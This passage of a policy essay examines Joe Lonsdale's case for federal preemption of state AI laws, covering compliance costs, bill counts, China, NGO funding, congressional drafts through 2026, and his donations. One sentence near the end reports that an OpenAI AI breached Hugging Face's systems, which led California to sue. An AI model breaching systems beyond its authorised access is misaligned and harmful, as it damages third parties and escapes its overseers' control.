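O'Donoghue, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that the relative cost is higher for startups. Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. But as of June 2025, she knew of no clear case in which a company couldn't obey two states' AI laws at once. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asks critics to name any contradictions. This is a good answer to claims of legal chaos but a weaker one to Lonsdale, who complains about the expense.

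*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) says the complaint "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. The AI companies that do so are mostly very large, as Lonsdale would predict. Congress also eventually set national standards for cars and food, partly because manufacturers asked for them.

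Lonsdale goes further and says the largest technology companies are "thrilled at the idea of a patchwork system". He names Amazon and Google as firms that could afford the lawyers. But the companies' own requests suggest otherwise. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, with preemption as the first item. It wanted "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. In exchange, companies would voluntarily work with the federal government and share what they learned about their models' risks and abilities. Participants would be protected from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Google asked for preemption too, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. O'Donoghue counts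 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies lobbying for the laxest legislation possible.

OpenAI has since been active at both the state and federal levels. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that the company's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while its president helps fund a political committee that campaigns for preemption.

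Lonsdale's argument can hold without the word "thrilled", because a large company might lose less from a patchwork of state laws than its small competitors do and still prefer to have no state rules at all. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) makes this version of the argument, saying that incumbents can handle many state laws while startups short of capital can't. But Google and OpenAI are asking for preemption, so Lonsdale can't treat support for it as a stand against Big Tech. The worry about capture also applies to the federal rule, since the same companies will try to shape it.

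### How many laws there are

The cost of a patchwork depends on how many laws are in it. Lonsdale's figure of more than 1,000 bills in a year is accurate, but he also calls them a "cascade of new laws", and most never became laws. The count varies with what one includes:

| Tracker, 2025 | What it counts | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | AI bills of every kind | 1,065 | 219 |
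| National Conference of State Legislatures | AI-related bills | 1,033 | about 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP | Bills that regulate private companies across sectors | 56 | 6 |

The Vanderbilt and IAPP figures come from *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, which favours regulation. The count of 1,033 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), and the number that passed comes from Reason. The third row is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*. The trackers' counts end on different dates, so the Vanderbilt and IAPP totals leave out SB 53 and RAISE, which governors signed later in the year.

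Many of the bills wouldn't have burdened a startup. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the largest group, 223 bills, dealt with how governments use AI. Adler judged that about 40 per cent of the supposed AI bills weren't about AI, and that about 90 per cent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier development. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, similarly wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the figure is correct but the vast majority of the bills are unimportant.

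Winters and Weiland also found that 62 per cent of the AI bills signed into law came from states that Trump won in 2024. That doesn't refute the worry about California, since one strict law in a large market can matter more than ten study commissions elsewhere. The number of bills introduced also keeps growing. EPIC's *Trump's Federal Trade Commission Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at roughly 1,500 by August, most of which will also fail. A startup's lawyers may have to track a bill that never passes, but that costs much less than complying with a law.

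### The race with China

Lonsdale argues that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and that Congress should remove state laws because they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. He offers little evidence that state laws would have this effect. The June essay says that America's adversaries are innovating rapidly and that Beijing "would love to see an AI mess in the United States". He told Bair in 2026 that falling behind would be dangerous and that America was still first. Neither statement shows that a state law has slowed any company. The June essay also says preemption would be worthwhile "even without the China factor".

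OpenAI makes a more developed version of this argument in its submission, saying that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A state could impose the same duties on a Chinese company that sells there, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from a firm with no American office. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on how much the duties cost, which OpenAI doesn't estimate.

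Supporting this argument would require evidence that a state law delayed a model or kept a product off the market, and that the delay was long compared with the American lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put that lead at six to nine months. Sacks was warning about overregulation by Washington, which preemption would not prevent. Lonsdale would have a strong argument if a state's paperwork held up each new model by three months, but the delay might be close to nothing if a compliance team wrote the safety report while engineers finished the model. SB 53 is now in force, so researchers could look for such delays.

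Lonsdale comes closest to offering evidence when he cites Europe, where he says regulation has "all but killed the sector". He says dozens of the state bills follow the European model. But most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act did not yet apply when he wrote, and Europe had trailed in software for decades. Thierer argues more persuasively that many years of digital regulation in general held Europe back. American companies, however, kept their lead even though they had to follow those rules when selling in Europe.

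Competition with China gives Congress a reason to handle security itself. Thierer notes that state officials lack access to classified intelligence relevant to frontier models, and Fu and Phillips-Robins also regard national security as a good starting point for federal rules. These points support making a federal body responsible for security, which the 2025 moratorium didn't do.

### Who is behind the bills

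Lonsdale's last argument concerns the motives behind the state bills. He says a "network of crony NGOs", some of them federally funded until recently, has pushed the bills, and he treats this as a reason for Congress to stop them. In the Fox essay he named one, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank that works with companies and policymakers. He wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to it over three financial years, and that FPF had advertised the grants as support for President Biden's executive order on AI but later removed the reference. He also said that lawmakers connected to FPF had sponsored the near-identical bills in the four states he criticised.

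Much of this is true. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published a letter in which Ted Cruz cited grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and showed that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had removed the executive order from the title of its press release about them. FPF also convened a working group of more than 200 state lawmakers. Its announcement lists steering committee members from all four states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

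The evidence doesn't connect the grants to the bills. FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied on 25 February 2025 that over 90 per cent of its funding was private and that no grant had paid for its work on state legislation. He wrote that the grants supported privacy technology and training on moving data across borders. He also said FPF had played no part in the Texas bill, whose sponsor had worked with a conservative think tank, and announced that it would withdraw from the working group. In his letter, Cruz asks how far the grants influenced FPF's state work but offers no proof that they did. A press release from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, nonetheless calls FPF "a key player" in the Texas bill. Federal grants can free an organisation's other money for other projects, so Polonetsky's accounting doesn't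 rule out all influence, but Lonsdale's charge remains unproved.

There is better evidence of influence by business. According to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, the human-resources company Workday endorsed the working group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool. Consumer groups also disliked the bills, complaining that a company could escape the duties by having a person review the AI's decisions, which might mean one employee approving whatever the software produced. This fits Lonsdale's theory of regulatory capture fairly well, and it has little to do with federal grants.

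His complaint that the bills were nearly identical also weakens his complaint about a patchwork. Polonetsky said the working group existed partly to prevent "conflicting and discordant AI laws". If it had succeeded, startups would have had to pay lawyers to track far fewer differences between state laws.

Lonsdale has also made a claim about Chinese money, though it concerned data centres rather than state AI bills. He told Bair that the "demonization" of data centres was "obviously, China spending a lot of money on TikTok", although he added that people had other reasons for distrust. The fullest case for foreign influence, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), is also mainly about data centres and chip export controls. It documents critical coverage in Chinese state media and a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy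 Singham, a US businessman living in Shanghai. Much of the other money it traces comes from Swiss and British donors. It acknowledges that prosecutors have charged no organisation in Singham's network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign weak. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres, but it saw no sign that they had changed the debate. Several groups that the Bitcoin Policy Institute named denied any Chinese funding. So did two Utah organisations that the investor Kevin O'Leary had accused of working for Beijing. NPR checked the tax filings of one and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community,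 and people can object to noise or higher electricity bills without any foreign funding.

Even if Lonsdale were right about who paid for what, he would still need to show that the bills were bad. A sponsor's stake in a bill is a good reason to read it closely, as the consumer groups did when they noticed the exception for human review. But a rule that makes an employer explain a rejection has the same benefits and drawbacks whoever drafted it. Legislators should judge the Cicero Institute's model bill by its contents too.

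## Later attempts at a federal standard and Lonsdale's part in them

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months of the Senate's 99–1 vote. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a national standard for AI, and the strongest bills before it would have left stricter state laws in place. Lonsdale's known part in these attempts is small. He gave money to a political network that campaigns for preemption and held a friendly public conversation with a White House official who wanted preemption.

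### The defence bill

On 20 November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes that bill every year, so a measure attached to it can become law even if it would fail on its own. President Trump said the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

The sponsors had still not published a text four days later, when Bullock wrote about the attempt. He guessed from the late timing that the text would resemble the moratorium, and he expected the attempt to fail. Congress left preemption out of the bill. NOTUS, a Washington news site, attributes both of the year's defeats to bipartisan opposition.

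Bullock suggested a trade that might win over some Democrats, in which Congress would override state laws only on subjects it regulated itself. If Congress protected AI whistleblowers and made frontier developers disclose their safety practices, for example, it could displace the parts of California's SB 53 that do the same. State laws on self-driving cars would survive, because the federal rules wouldn't cover cars. This trade would have given Lonsdale much less than the moratorium, since Colorado could have kept its rules on hiring and lending.

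### President Trump's executive order

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order directs federal agencies and can't preempt state law as a statute can, because only Congress can pass a federal law. An agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power, but no statute clearly gives any agency power over AI in general. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is too broad as a general rule about agencies, but it is roughly right for AI until Congress acts.

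The order therefore worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and declare states with such laws ineligible for BEAD money, which would have revived the Senate's broadband condition without a vote in Congress. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its power over deceptive practices displaces state rules.

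Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that most of this had not happened by 22 June 2026. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up a litigation task force on 9 January. The Commerce Department had not published its list, which also held up the Communications Commission, because its deadline was counted from the list's publication.

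The task force had an early success in Colorado. On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it entirely three days later. Because Colorado agreed to the pause so early, the case is weak evidence about whether the act was unconstitutional. By June the state's lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected Governor Polis to sign.

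So a company and the Justice Department stopped the law that Lonsdale had criticised by name, without help from Congress. Dealing with many states this way would be slow, because a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time and the challenger has to prove that the law is invalid. Jung adds that the department would face a harder task in cases it brought without a private company.

### The White House framework

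In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked for statutes that would "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". The framework had no legal force. Read literally, it was milder than the moratorium, because a state could keep an AI-specific law if the burden was reasonable. But somebody would have to decide which burdens were undue, and Cantwell had already objected to similar wording in the Blackburn–Cruz amendment.

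Senators also wrote drafts. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March. It would override state laws that conflict with its provisions, which fits her earlier position that Congress should pass federal rules before displacing state ones.

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks the bill would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because practices that companies may ignore are hardly a thorough federal scheme.

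### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt to combine preemption with federal duties. It would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years after it became law. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and any rules on what happens after development, such as how companies distribute, sell and use AI products.

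In return, large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Much of the 269-page draft had little to do with the states. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would have written existing federal AI programmes into law, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that it would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

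Three years is much shorter than the moratorium's original ten, though Congress could have extended the bar, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes.

Lonsdale has taken no widely reported position on the draft, so any comparison with his views is an inference. The draft's distinction between developing AI and using it looks close to his distinction between "the math" and outcomes, but the two would treat some laws differently. The draft would probably have let Colorado keep a rule like its requirement that employers explain rejections, because that rule concerns the use of AI, while Lonsdale would probably have Congress preempt it. He might also have disliked the draft's audits, since his institute warns in its principles against extensive testing before deployment.

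The draft's effect on California and New York is harder to predict. A company's safety framework under SB 53 describes how it develops models, which suggests that the draft would have preempted that requirement. But SB 53 also requires a report when a company releases a new model, and California could have argued that this rule concerned distribution. Anthropic said that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

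House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Their commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, denounced every effort to preempt the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected instead that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stronger federal duties might have satisfied that group, though not Foushee.

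Obernolte and Trahan then led a separate bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, in July. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Pressure for a federal minimum was growing in the Senate too. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups asked for mandatory safety standards and independent audits, with states remaining free to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

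### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. Without a Republican majority in either chamber, supporters of preemption will no longer be able to pass it through reconciliation. Democrats will still face the Senate filibuster and Trump's veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to lighter rules.

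*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

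| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main federal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

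Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican among the sponsors. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Lonsdale has taken no widely reported position on these bills either. Judging by what he told CNBC in May, he would object most to the MONITOR Act, because its approval requirement resembles the "FDA for AI" he opposes. All three bills would add a federal regulator without removing the state laws he complains about. By the end of 2026, the leading proposals set a federal standard but did not preempt state laws, unlike the bill he defended in 2025, which included preemption without a standard.

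On 22 November a bipartisan council of governors published principles for AI in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Under these principles, the federal government would deal with national and international risks from AI development, while states would protect their residents and govern how people use AI. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors also wanted independent safety reviews of advanced models, and rules that neither conflict nor favour large companies. Their division of responsibilities is close to the one in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and Lonsdale shares their concern for small companies. But the governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to consult the states first.

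By contrast, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed on 18 November that the state should be able to shut down an AI system in an emergency, set baseline safety standards and require outside oversight of developers. He would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Newsom called the plan a template for federal law, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). He leaves office in January, so the plan's future depends on his successor and the legislature. By Lonsdale's criteria, it is about the clearest case for preemption that any state has offered, because it would regulate how companies develop models before anyone has suffered harm.

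Two days earlier, California had also used the kind of law that Lonsdale would leave to the states. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Bonta relied on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old claim for harm to rights that the public shares, neither of which was written for AI. Rubio-Licht quotes Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the legal arguments "novel" and "untested". She also thought that waiting until after the damage was a losing strategy. Lonsdale's supporters will have a good example of what existing law can do if Bonta wins, but the case for rules like Newsom's will be stronger if he loses because the old claims don't fit.

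### Lonsdale and Leading the Future

Lonsdale's clearest contribution to the campaign for preemption is financial. Fortune (2025) named him among the initial supporters of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Leading the Future advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna.

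The network described Lonsdale as one of its main donors, but the only contribution reported from its Federal Election Commission filings is $250,000. His company Lonsdale Enterprises had given that amount to American Mission by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS. Citation Needed, a site that tracks political spending by technology companies, describes American Mission as the network's Republican-facing affiliate. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, so his gift was 0.2 per cent of that total and a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave.

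Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists Leading the Future's own top donors up to the end of March 2026, down to a gift of $100,000, and Lonsdale is not among them. He may have given more elsewhere in the network, which includes Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Build American AI ran the network's $10 million advertising campaign for preemption. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Nathan Leamer, who oversaw the campaign, was at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption in November 2025. There is no public evidence that Lonsdale paid for the advertisements or helped write them.

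The network's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and so was not an obvious ally for the network.

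Lonsdale's donation can't be tied to that race. Transformer records from March 2026 show that another affiliate, Think Big, spent money against Bores, while American Mission was supporting a Republican in Georgia. Donating to one part of a network frees up money for the others, but $250,000 would have made little difference to a contest of this size. Lonsdale also isn't responsible for what the network said about Bores, unless he repeated it himself.

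The network became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. The new Congress was less likely than the previous one to preempt state AI laws.

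Lonsdale's other contribution was a podcast conversation in late 2025 in which Kratsios, the science adviser, argued for a federal standard. It mattered a little more than an ordinary podcast because Trump's December order made Kratsios one of two officials responsible for drafting the recommendations to Congress on preemption. Lonsdale was sympathetic, but nothing suggests that he influenced the order or the framework.

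### His investments

Lonsdale has money in several companies that preemption would affect, including 8VC's AI startups, Anthropic and SpaceX. He disclosed the Anthropic and SpaceX holdings in June 2026. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so he has a stake in two frontier developers, including xAI, which sued Colorado.

These interests partly conflict. By his own argument, a patchwork of state laws would hurt 8VC's startups and protect large companies from their competition, so Anthropic might gain from the laws he wants to remove. Anthropic has also backed the network that opposes Leading the Future, and it asked for narrow preemption, whereas Lonsdale had defended a very broad kind. But shareholders can profit from lighter regulation even when the company's managers ask for more regulation.

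As with the backers of the state bills, Lonsdale's stake is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't prove them false. He may have invested in AI because he already believed it would do great good under light rules. As an investor in small companies, he is also well placed to see what compliance costs them, though that experience doesn't prove him right unless he publishes the costs.
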